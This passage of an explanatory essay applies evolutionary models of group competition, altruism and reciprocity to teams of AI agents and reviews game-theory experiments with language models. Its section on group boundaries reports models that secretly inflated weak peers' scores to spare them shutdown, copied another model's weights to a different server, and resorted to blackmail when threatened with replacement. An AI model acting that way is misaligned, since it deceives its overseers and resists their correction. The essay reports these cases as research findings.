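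*The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), a review by Hannes Rusch, warns against overlooking, when interpreting such models, that fighters may benefit from their own fighting, in which case they make no sacrifice. Choi and Bowles had checked this and found that a fighter does gain from its group's better chance of victory, but in most states of the population, someone who became a fighter would still lose more than the 0.01 that an altruist contributes to the public good.

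The other mistake is to overlook that assumptions about war can make group members highly related. Choi and Bowles reply that close kin play no special part, because groups are large and both migration and mate choice are random. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures similarity from any source, and filling an emptied group with the children of one other group makes its members more alike. Choi and Bowles explain their result by who meets whom in war, so the dispute is again partly about what to call the process.

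Rusch also objects, in *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior during Violent Intergroup Conflict* (2013), that these models often treat war as symmetrical, ignoring the difference between attack and defence. This matters because people fight much harder when defending themselves, according to the evidence he reviews in *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict* (2023). Armies also overcome free riding with pay, medals, promotion and punishment, none of which appear in Choi and Bowles's model. Real wars may therefore require less altruism than the model does.

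The rule that evenly matched groups rarely fight keeps parochial altruists out of wars that would kill them for almost no gain. In such wars, where Δ is close to zero, few civilians die and the winner gains almost no places for its children. Choi and Bowles justify the rule by observing that humans and other primates avoid costly fights between equals. But Rusch's 2023 review lists reasons why groups fight even when both would be better off at peace, such as misjudging each other or being unable to trust each other's promises. If equal groups often went to war for such reasons, the warlike state would probably be harder to sustain.

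Researchers also disagree about how common war was before farming. One widely cited study from 2013 examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers, attributed 34% of them to conflict between groups, and concluded that foragers were not particularly warlike. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, shows that the study counted a society as having no war deaths whenever its sources described no specific death. The Yukaghir of Siberia were counted this way, although the study's own source describes raids, captives and night watches. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war is older than farming, but that cooperation between groups is also part of human evolution. He also warns that recent foragers, many of whom live among powerful farming neighbours, are poor guides to the distant past. The evidence for early war is therefore stronger than the evidence for any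 particular death rate, and the model requires a death rate.

Recent experiments offer only mixed support for the link between altruism and hostility. In five studies with 1,121 people, Böhm and colleagues measured people's generosity towards their own group separately from their preference for it over another group. Both helped predict how much rival German football fans would pay to benefit their side and hurt the other. But in four of the five studies, more generous people were also more tolerant of outsiders. Across all five, 43% of measurements showed a generous person who treated both groups alike, and 14% showed one who mildly favoured their own. In the model, tolerant altruists are rare in both stable states. However, giving away small sums of money is a much weaker test of altruism than going to war.

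The model also predicts that conflict increases both generosity towards one's own group and parochialism. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people living near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own group than those living further away, but no more parochial. Among 236 Americans, people were more parochial towards groups with which they saw more conflict, but no more generous towards their own.

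Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, tested hostility more directly. They put 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party in groups of three, each facing a group of Republicans. Participants could keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend the same amount to help their own group and hurt the other. Those who valued their own group more were no more likely to choose the harmful option. Those who expected the Republicans to attack were more likely to choose it, but only when the Republicans could do damage. If people work this way, they can make sacrifices for their group without wanting to harm others, and they turn hostile mainly when they feel threatened.

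### Competition without war

Competition between groups can also reduce conflict within them even when nobody dies. In 2007, the biologists H. Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler proposed a tug-of-war model of insect societies. According to ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'*, they found that competition between groups can ultimately produce a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it resembles a single animal.

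In a nested contest of this kind, members compete for shares of what their group wins, while the group competes with others for the total. The following simple version, which is not Reeve and Hölldobler's own, shows how this works. Each of n members divides its effort between claiming a bigger share and helping its group to win more. G groups compete for a fixed prize, and each group and each member gets a share in proportion to its effort. If members are unrelated and each does what is best for itself, they spend a fraction

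(G − 1)/(Gn − 1)

of their effort on helping the group. The table shows this fraction for groups of five. In the second column, each member values a groupmate's gain at half of its own, as Hamilton's rule suggests for full siblings. In the third, members value each other's gains as their own.

| Competing groups | Relatedness 0 | Relatedness ½ | Relatedness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – |
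| 2 | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Very many | 20% | 60% | 100% |

A rival group makes all members more helpful, but unrelated members still spend at least 80% of their effort fighting over shares. Among fully related members, a single rival group is enough to end the infighting. Groups of copies would count as fully related if selection acts on their shared weights, and as unrelated if training rewards each agent for its own score.

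According to the abstract of Reeve and Hölldobler's paper, quoted in Khan (2007), *Group selection & the bugs*, the most elaborate cooperation in insects occurs among relatives, which fits the table, and large colonies usually cooperate more elaborately than small ones. The simple contest predicts the opposite effect of size, since the fraction falls to 1% with two competing groups of 50 unrelated members. Something other than size must therefore hold large colonies together.

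### Experiments with people

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, tested the effect of competition on 192 students in Finland. Each round, four players received 20 units each and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player therefore lost half a unit for every unit contributed. In the competitive version, the experimenters also paired groups and compared their total earnings. The group that earned more gained twice the difference, the other group lost the same amount, and members shared the gain or loss equally. Players were anonymous and changed groups every round, so they could not build trust or punish anyone.

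Over ten rounds, players earned 333 units on average with competition and 251 without, which implies that they contributed about 13 of their 20 units per round with competition and 5 without. Contributions declined over time in the ordinary game, as they usually do, but stayed nearly constant in the competitive one. Players in the competitive game also reported more anger at free riders (14 points more on a 100-point scale) and slightly more guilt when they earned more than the rest of their group.

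But with competition, contributing was not a sacrifice, because each contributed unit cost the player half a unit in the common pot and earned it another half through the contest, leaving its income unchanged. The same can happen in the five-agent game, where a contribution costs an agent 0.4 and raises its group's total by 2. If the poorer group had to pay the richer one the full difference in their totals, the contributor's fifth of the extra 2 would be 0.4, exactly covering its loss. With a larger transfer, even a selfish agent would contribute. But a free rider would still end up ahead of its groupmates, so selection among members of the same group would still favour free riding.

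Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, tested the effect of comparison between groups without transfers. In their experiment, 216 students in Germany played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three or four, with 12 tokens per round. Each token contributed returned 0.7 to every member in groups of three and 0.4 in groups of four, so the contributor always lost money. After each round, some groups learned only their own average contribution, while others also saw that of another group whose choices could not affect their earnings.

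| | Own average only | Other group's average too |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, all rounds | 4.0 tokens | 5.5 tokens |
| Groups of three, last ten rounds | 3.5 tokens | 5.6 tokens |
| Groups of four, all rounds | 2.7 tokens | 4.1 tokens |
| Groups of four, last ten rounds | 1.7 tokens | 3.2 tokens |

Being able to compare their group with another raised players' contributions by about 40% overall. Players whose group had fallen behind increased their contributions more than players whose group was ahead reduced theirs. But players reacted more strongly to their own groupmates than to the other group. A player that had given more than its groupmates cut its next contribution by about two thirds of the difference. In groups of four, contributions still fell over time with the comparison, but more slowly than without it.

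This is better evidence of sacrifice than the Finnish experiment, because the players gave up money that the rival group could not affect. But they stayed with the same partners for 20 rounds, so some may have contributed hoping the others would reciprocate. Neither experiment included anything like war, and the experimenters imposed the groups in both. Both experiments show that competition can increase how much people do for their group within an hour or so, long before any selection could take place.

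### From foragers to AI agents

Choi and Bowles note that their model could replace inheritance from parents with learning, including learning from peers, and that this change would be needed to draw conclusions about present-day behaviour. The cultural interpretation that Böhm and colleagues examine also replaces inheritance with learning. These works extend the argument from genes to habits that spread by copying. They do not discuss AI, so most of the comparison below is inference.

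| In the model | Nearest equivalent for AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Traits pass from parents to children | Deployers reuse weights and prompts or copy those of others | Choi and Bowles for learning in place of inheritance; inference for AI |
| A fighter dies | An agent ends its run or spoils its own task | Inference |
| The losing group dies | A deployer loses its customers or drops a model | Inference |
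| Winners repopulate the losers' site | The winner runs more copies, or the loser switches to the winner's model | Inference |
| People migrate | A team adds another supplier's model, or developers copy each other's methods | Boudry and Friederich for shared improvements; inference for the rest |
| Group size | The number of different models in a team | Inference |

The comparison between foragers and AI agents is weakest for the death of a fighter. A forager who dies has no more children, but an agent that ends its run still has as many successors. Ending the run affects the model only if the failed run becomes training data and the reward depends on the agent's own score. The loss of future children, which makes fighting hard to explain in foragers, may therefore have no equivalent once a model has left training.

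Victory could spread a habit more completely among AI agents than in the evolutionary model. In that model, the children that winners send out inherit a random mix of their parents' traits, so altruism and hostility keep getting separated. If a defeated deployer switches its whole team to the winner's AI model, every new agent has exactly the winner's habits. Self-sacrifice would then spread together with the winner's attitude to outsiders, whether hostile or tolerant.

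In Choi and Bowles's model, migration brings non-altruists into groups of altruists and makes groups more alike. Among AI agents, these two effects can occur separately. A deployer brings in a non-altruist when it adds a free-riding model from another supplier to its team. Developers can make teams more alike without mixing them, by copying a rival's training methods or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation would add no free riders to any team, but it would still remove the differences that selection between groups needs. Switching to a new supplier replaces a whole team at once, so it resembles repopulation more than migration.

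Starting every agent from the same saved weights helps to limit mixing. Many animals have a similar safeguard because each begins life as a single cell. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that this bottleneck shifts selection from the cells within a body to whole bodies, exposing cheating cells to selection. The parallel with copies of a model is an inference, and it holds only for habits that come from the weights.

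Group size also matters less for copies. Larger groups of foragers differ less from one another because each person's traits are a separate draw from the population. Whether a team has five copies of one model or a thousand, they count as a single draw, so the team can grow without becoming more like its rivals. If teams were made up of many models chosen at random, larger size would reduce the differences between teams, as it does among foragers.

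The biggest difference is that groups of AI agents can compete without being hostile. In the model, altruism depends on parochialism because groups have a fixed size and peaceful groups never displace each other. Deployers compete for customers, and a successful one can start more agents the same day. Sacrifice could therefore spread among AI agents that are not hostile to other groups, provided that it improves what the customer buys. In July 2026 the volunteers' experiments did not improve the score, so a deployer whose agents behaved like that would have gained no advantage over its rivals.

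Competition between groups is also not a reliable support for cooperation by itself. *Super-additive cooperation*, a study of evolutionary models, finds that such competition sustains cooperation only under a delicate combination of conditions, including low migration and contests whose outcomes depend closely on how much the groups differ. The second condition would fail if customers could not tell a product made by five contributors from one made by four. In Choi and Bowles's model, wars never stop entirely because migration, mutation and chance variation in births keep making some groups stronger than others. Teams of copies lack these sources of small random differences.

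## Repeated interaction, alone and combined with competition

Rivalry between groups sustains sacrifice only under narrow conditions. Reciprocity may do better, because agents that expect to meet again can reward help and punish refusals. A group whose members reliably trade help also needs fewer sacrifices.

### When the threat of defection is enough

In the points version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that after each round the two play again with probability δ, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns

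3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At this threshold the players expect to play only two rounds. The threshold is lower if defecting brings a smaller gain or a larger lasting loss. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the method to a seller that earns 3 from each honest sale, or 4 by selling poor goods as good ones, after which the buyer never returns. The seller can expect to earn at least as much by staying honest if the chance of another sale is at least one in four.

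In the five-agent public goods game, a lone free rider gets 2.4 instead of 2, and then 0 in every later round if the others stop contributing. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 0.4/2.4, or one in six. Hamilton's rule gave the same figure for relatedness, because in both cases the agent gives up 0.4 for a chance at 2.4. With relatedness, this is the chance that the benefit reaches agents with the same trait, while with repetition it is the chance that the agent itself benefits from the others' later contributions. However, the contributors can punish a free rider only by withholding their work from everyone, so if they mistake a crashed agent for a free rider, they could end cooperation for the whole group.

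The players must also not know which round is the last. If they know, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models that played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be cooperated about 90% of the time, right up to the end. People who know the number of rounds often cooperate early and stop near the end. An agent that can see its remaining budget is in a similar position, since it knows roughly when its run will end.

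### An act that ends the run

If an agent ends its own run by helping, its chance of another round is zero, which is below every threshold. The act could still repay earlier help, but nobody can enforce the repayment, because the agent already has the benefit and loses nothing by refusing. Partners that foresee this should stop helping an agent whose budget is almost gone.

In July 2026, the recruiters sought out agents with little budget left. These agents had the least to lose if the others stopped helping them, so they should have been the hardest to persuade if reciprocity were the only motive. Some agreed, which is easier to explain by how little they gave up or by habits from training.

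Any return for such an act has to go to someone other than the agent, such as its copies. If the copies belong to the same group, repaying them is a case of relatedness and group reward rather than reciprocity. If they work for another deployer, the agent's own deployer gains nothing from the repayment.

The return may instead go to the agent's deployer. Suppose an agent working for one company ends its run to give another company a result worth 3, its own deployer loses 1 as a result, and the second company's agents later do the same in return. The companies are the players in this repeated game, and each gains by keeping up the exchange if the chance of dealing with the other again is at least 1/3, however briefly its agents run. The companies are trading, but the agent has made a sacrifice, because its own score falls and it never receives the repayment. Reciprocity explains why a deployer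 might want its agents to act this way, but an agent still needs an instruction or a trained habit to do so.

### Memory and a lasting identity

To reciprocate, an agent has to recognise its partner, know how the partner behaved before, and have something to withhold next time. The table shows how far these conditions hold for different parties, as inferred from how agents work.

| Party | Record of past dealings | How a partner can recognise it later |
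|---|---|---|
| An agent during a long run | Its context | By its name, if it keeps one |
| A fresh agent replacing an earlier one | Notes and shared files, if any | By its deployer's account |
| Copies working for different deployers | None in common | Not reliably, since the same model may serve a friend or a rival |
| A deployer | Logs and contracts | By its legal or business identity |

Deployers thus meet the conditions best, and agents meet them mostly within a single run. Experiments suggest that language models can use a partner's past behavior. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies and detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

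More memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four social dilemmas. Two or three copies of a model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. Agents with no history mostly defected. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was highest with a short history, typically five rounds or fewer, and declined as the history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds, and in 21% when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

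Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of the retaliation stays in the prompt and provokes more. To test whether the content of the history mattered and not just its length, they replaced it with an invented cooperative record of the same length, and cooperation largely recovered. They also fine-tuned one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, although they had trained it on only one. A few early accidental defections could therefore end reciprocity in a long-running group, unless its agents look ahead or keep only a short record.

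Evidence is mixed on whether agents respond to the chance that they will meet again. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents that could gossip about one another's conduct cooperated more when future rounds counted for more, as the threshold predicts. Most models showed this effect, especially reasoning models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compares single games with the last round of repeated games and finds that repetition reduced cooperation more often than it raised it. But agents have the least to gain from cooperating in the last round, so this result is a poor guide to earlier rounds. A later version of the paper, which tested four models, found that the effect depended on the model and on whether agents communicated in words or numbers.

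Changing partners weakens reciprocity more clearly. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models all defected in social dilemmas played only once. Repeated play with the same partner led to cooperation, but this declined sharply when partners varied. That is an obstacle for deployers whose agents meet many strangers briefly.

### How reciprocity undermines itself

Reciprocity may not last even when agents have good memory and expect many future interactions. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr argue that competition between groups and repeated interaction often sustain cooperation together, but that neither does so reliably alone.

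The transfer game has two players, who each start with 1 unit. The first player gives the second any part of its unit, and the amount doubles on the way. The second then gives the first any part of its own original unit, which also doubles. If both give everything, each ends with 2. If both give nothing, each keeps 1. If only the first player gives everything, it ends with 0 and the second with 3. Players can choose how much to cooperate, unlike in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where they either cooperate or defect.

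Efferson and colleagues simulate the evolution of strategies in 40 groups of 24 individuals under three scenarios. Each strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer.

| Scenario | Games within the group | Games with another group | Contests between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interactions | Repeated, usually 100 times | None | No |
| Group competition | Once | Once | Yes |
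| Joint | Repeated, usually 100 times | Once | Yes |

Under repeated interaction alone, cooperation usually evolves and then collapses. At first, strategies called escalators take over, which give more than they received until both sides give everything. The collapse is caused by ambiguous reciprocity, which gives more than it received after a small transfer and less after a large one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose an escalator answers a transfer of x with a + (1 − a)x, where a is what it gives a partner that gave nothing. Suppose an ambiguous player answers with 0.3 + 0.4x, so it gives 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving everything. When two escalators play each other for long enough, both end up giving everything and earn 2 per round, whatever the value of a. Against an ambiguous player, an escalator's earnings depend heavily on a.

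| What the escalator gives after receiving nothing (a) | Escalators earn from each other | An ambiguous player earns from the escalator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

While everyone is an escalator, selection favors neither generous nor cautious ones, so a drifts by chance. Once a rises above 0.5, ambiguous players earn more than escalators and spread. Two ambiguous players end up giving 0.5 each, and each earns 1.5. A de-escalator, which gives only 40% of what its partner gave, earns 1.57 when paired with an ambiguous player, so de-escalators replace ambiguous players. When everyone is a de-escalator, transfers shrink to nothing and each player earns 1.

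In the simulations, cooperation through repetition never persisted when players could use ambiguous strategies. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little difference, as did quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers restricted the strategies available to players. They consider this restriction arbitrary, because a small mutation in an ordinary strategy can produce an ambiguous one. Ambiguous players soon disappear, so their absence among real people isn't evidence that the strategy never arose.

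Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar weakness. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Players who always cooperate do just as well among tit-for-tat players, so their number can grow by chance until players who always defect can exploit them. Models with only these three strategies somewhat overestimate cooperation compared with models that include every rule based on the partner's last move.

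A newer paper, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), suggests the opposite. It simulates populations in which individuals copy more successful ones or occasionally experiment with a random strategy. With 100 individuals and rare experiments, many prisoner's dilemmas got stuck at low payoffs. With 1,000 individuals, one in a hundred of whom tried a random strategy at each step, every prisoner's dilemma reached the highest possible payoff without any contests between groups. Nowak explains that frequent experiments in a large population maintain a variety of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards players who forgive everything. They also help tit-for-tat-like strategies appear among defectors.

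Both results are about drift, but players in Nowak's games can only cooperate or defect, so no strategy can settle on giving half each time. Which result applies to AI agents depends partly on what they exchange. An agent that can either share a file or withhold it is closer to Nowak's game. An agent that decides how much time to spend on another's problem can quietly do a little less, which is closer to the transfer game.

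### Why competition between groups helps only in combination

In the group competition scenario, individuals play once with a member of their own group and once with a member of another. Paired groups then sometimes compete. As in Choi and Bowles's model, similar groups compete less often and the winner's descendants replace the loser. Here, however, the group with more resources is more likely to win. Individuals also compete to reproduce within their group, and either 8 or 16 of the 24 members migrate each generation.

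The scenario fails partly because the groups soon become alike, which leaves few differences for contests to act on. The timing of migration also matters. If members move after playing but before the contest, they take the gains from cooperation with them, and a cooperative group may have no more resources than its rival when the contest starts. For deployers, the nearest equivalent would be useful methods leaking to competitors before customers choose between deployers.

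Cooperative groups may also compete with each other. If a cooperative group's descendants take over a neighbouring territory and groups stay where they are, the next contest is between two cooperative groups, while uncooperative groups compete with other uncooperative groups. Efferson and colleagues vary how much groups move by letting none, half or all of them relocate in each generation. For AI agents, the extreme case of similar groups competing is two rival deployers that run the same model.

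In the joint scenario, repetition makes cooperation within a group nearly self-supporting, so contests between groups do not have to overcome a strong individual incentive to defect at every step. Competition protects that cooperation from drift, because a group in which ambiguous players start to spread earns less and tends to lose to a group that still consists of escalators. Cooperation within groups often became high and stable even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies. In the five-agent game without repetition, that share had to exceed a third. In a University of Zurich summary, Efferson describes cooperation based on repetition as a "fragile state" that competition stabilises.

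When repeated interaction and competition were combined, cooperation survived under many conditions in which neither mechanism could sustain it alone, including high migration. It did not always evolve, and it weakened when related groups kept meeting each other. Individuals treated outsiders differently, opening with small transfers and giving back less than they received. This behavior is less extreme than the hostility in the models of parochial altruism, and it arises partly by chance, because dealings with outsiders have little effect on success.

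### Two groups in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues tested these predictions on adults from the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups of farmers who lived about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostility between them. The researchers chose the area because state institutions have little influence there, so personal ties and local norms govern much of social life.

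The experiment used a single round of the transfer game. Each player received 5 kina, about half of a good day's wage for a labourer. The first player transferred between 0 and 5 kina, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning what the first player had sent, the second player stated how much to give back for each of the six possible transfers. Players knew only which group their partner came from. The reported statistics imply that about 70 pairs played.

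The odds that first players made a higher transfer were about six times as great when the second player belonged to their own group. Second players tended to give back more than they had received when the first player was from their own group, and less when the first player was an outsider. In the simulations, only the joint scenario reliably produced this combination.

This is good evidence that people reciprocate differently with insiders and outsiders, but weaker evidence about how that difference arose, because it covers two groups at one time and norms learned during life could produce the same behaviour. The match with the model is stronger evidence than a general preference for one's own group would be, because it includes how people respond to each size of transfer.

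The disagreement over repeated interaction predates this experiment. Delton and Krasnow (2014) defend a model in which people cooperate with strangers as a by-product of a psychology for starting long, beneficial relationships. Mistaking a lasting partner for a stranger forfeits those benefits, so it is better to be friendly when in doubt. Efferson and colleagues object that this presupposes that repetition leads to cooperation. In their own model, strategies need to remember only one transfer, so the collapse does not depend on implausibly long memories. When they let players make mistakes, repetition alone still failed, and repetition combined with competition succeeded under a wider range of conditions.

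Competition can favour reciprocity even without groups. In *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025) simulated 240 individuals who met in games that varied in how tempting it was to exploit a cooperative partner. The habit of matching a partner's behaviour spread more readily where the risk of exploitation was high, because it protects against exploitation as well as rewarding cooperation. Rivalry between deployers might therefore make their agents more reciprocal without making them more generous.

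### A tournament between teams of language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tried to reproduce the combined effect with three small open models (Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b). Six players, all running on the same model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player could leave a match after any round and had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament. The prompt called the two choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the models.

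The repeated-interaction condition had no teams, and each player played the other five, for 15 matches in all. In the other two conditions, the players formed two teams of three. Under group competition, they played only the opposing team, for 9 matches in all. In the combined condition, they played both teammates and opponents, for 15 matches in all. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model. The table gives the share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the share for first rounds in brackets.

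| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly with teammates. Cogito instead cooperated most under group competition, even though every opponent there was a rival, and it made little distinction between the teams. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it cooperated out of habit, without much strategy.

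The main result is hard to interpret because the prompts gave players a different goal in each condition: the highest personal score under repeated interaction, the highest group score under group competition, and both in the combined condition. A player who cares about the group's score should cooperate with a teammate even if they meet only once and there is no rival team. Cooperating earns the pair 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. The instruction to aim for a high group score could therefore have produced the extra cooperation by itself.

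The mix of partners also changed, with 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition played between teammates, compared with none under group competition. If matches were equally long and each model cooperated with rivals at the same rate in both conditions, Phi4 would have to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to reach its overall 43%. Qwen3 would have to do so about 46% of the time to reach its own overall rate. The rise in cooperation therefore does not necessarily mean that either model became more generous towards rivals.

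The group competition condition also differs from the scenario in the evolutionary model, where every game is played once and people play their own group as well as outsiders. In that condition, Tonini and Galke's players met rivals repeatedly and never met teammates, so it cannot show what competition does without repetition. The first rounds were not one-off encounters either. The prompt hid the opponent's identity, but a player in the combined condition could expect two of its five opponents to be teammates.

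The paper's table also gives 0 points for mutual defection and −1 to a lone cooperator, while the prompt gives 1 and 0. The threshold for cooperation would be 0.4 with the table's payoffs and 0.5 with the prompt's. A sample history in the prompt gives a lone cooperator 0 points, so the agents probably played by the prompt's payoffs. The discrepancy would not change the ranking of the conditions, but it makes the tournament harder to replicate exactly.

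A cleaner test would give every player the same goal and change only whether matches repeat and whether a rival team exists. It would also report cooperation with teammates separately in every condition. The reported margins of error probably understate the uncertainty, because each condition had five tournaments with many linked rounds in each.

The closest experiments from 2026 use different designs. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites Tonini and Galke's result alongside an earlier study in which competitive survival pressure made debating models compete excessively and do their task worse. Tewolde and colleagues tested stronger models, including Gemini 3, but without rival groups. When they simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, cooperation increased when games were repeated and under the other arrangements they tried, but the models defected throughout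 in single games. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices.

Mediators and contracts worked best. Players could let a mediator make their decisions, while under a contract they paid each other depending on what they did. A contract might even cover an act that ends an agent's run, since the payment could go to the agent's deployer.

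## Whom an agent counts as its group

Contracts and repeated dealings let agents cooperate without anyone losing in the end. Self-sacrifice leaves an agent worse off for the benefit of its group, which could be anything from a few copies of itself to all AI agents. The group's boundary matters because the same act can raise one group's total score and lower another's. In practice, an agent counts others as part of its group if it will give up some of its own score when the others gain more than it loses.

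### Five possible boundaries

Suppose a shipping company runs a team of agents that check invoices. One of them runs on a model called M and has enough budget left to earn 1 more point on its own invoices. Another agent asks it to spend that budget testing a tool, which would earn the other agent 3 points. The first agent's answer depends on who is asking and on whom it counts as its group. (N is a different model.)

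| The agent's group | A teammate on model N asks | An agent of the company's scheduling team, on model N, asks | A rival company's agent, on model M, asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its copies | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Its team | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| All its deployer's agents | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| All AI agents | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Its deployer's agents and the people they serve | Helps, unless the delay costs a customer more | Helps, unless the delay costs a customer more | Refuses, unless the company agrees |

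The company wants its agent to help its two colleagues and refuse the rival. An agent that counts only its team as its group refuses the scheduling agent, so the company saves 1 point but misses out on 3. An agent that counts all AI agents helps the rival, so the company loses 1 point and its competitor gains 3. An agent that counts its copies refuses colleagues that run on other models and helps rivals that run on its own, because companies mix models within teams and rent the same models as their competitors. Helping a rival can still benefit the company if the rival returns the favour, but the company can arrange that by contract without widening its agent's group.

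Including people in the group matters when their interests differ from the agents'. Agents that leave people out may help one another at people's expense, for example by hiding each other's mistakes or keeping prices high.

Some models already protect other models against the wishes of the people in charge. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated the scores of weak peers to save them from shutdown and copied another model's weights to a different server. The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song said the prompt did not mention protecting peers. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats this behaviour as a third stage, after resisting changes to their own preferences and resorting to blackmail when threatened with replacement. These acts suggest that the models count other AI models as part of their group.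 But a model loses nothing by inflating a peer's score, so the acts are little evidence of what a model would give up for its group.

### Bias towards one's own group

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people give more to members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether language models do the same when giving means keeping less for themselves. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of single decisions. In one version it could only divide the ten points between two others, and in another it could also keep points for itself. Chen ran about 4,400 of these simulations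 on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave to the outsider. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees each candidate's group but no record of earlier rounds. The history effect is the favouritism that the record of the ten rounds adds.

| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, agent can keep points | History effect, giving is free | History effect, agent can keep points |
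|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, the group label alone made some models give almost everything to their own side. When they could keep points, the label mattered much less and the history much more. Chen notes that no earlier minimal-group study of language models let agents keep points, so those studies probably overstate the effect of a bare label.

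This giving isn't a sacrifice, because it moves points from giver to receiver without changing the total. But the history changed how much agents were willing to lose. Without it, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With it, all but two models kept between 0 and 2.8.

Chen tested what the agents took from the history by replacing it with invented ones. The model gpt-5.6-terra gave its own side 9 points more than the outsider when each group in the history had favoured itself, and gave the outsider 9 points more when its own group had favoured the other group. When everybody had divided points evenly, the difference was 0.2. The direction reversed in the same way in all fifteen OpenAI models. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed attachment to the group. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception,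 because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

A boundary that agents learn from each other's behaviour can also shift. In one test, two named members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave less even to group members who had taken no part. When the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders, gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism towards its group recovered to 9.3 points, compared with 6.9 when the offenders returned the points, 6.1 when they apologised and 2.3 when nobody did anything. A few exploiters can therefore make an agent they exploit less loyal to the whole group, but the other members can largely repair the damage by publicly reprimanding them.

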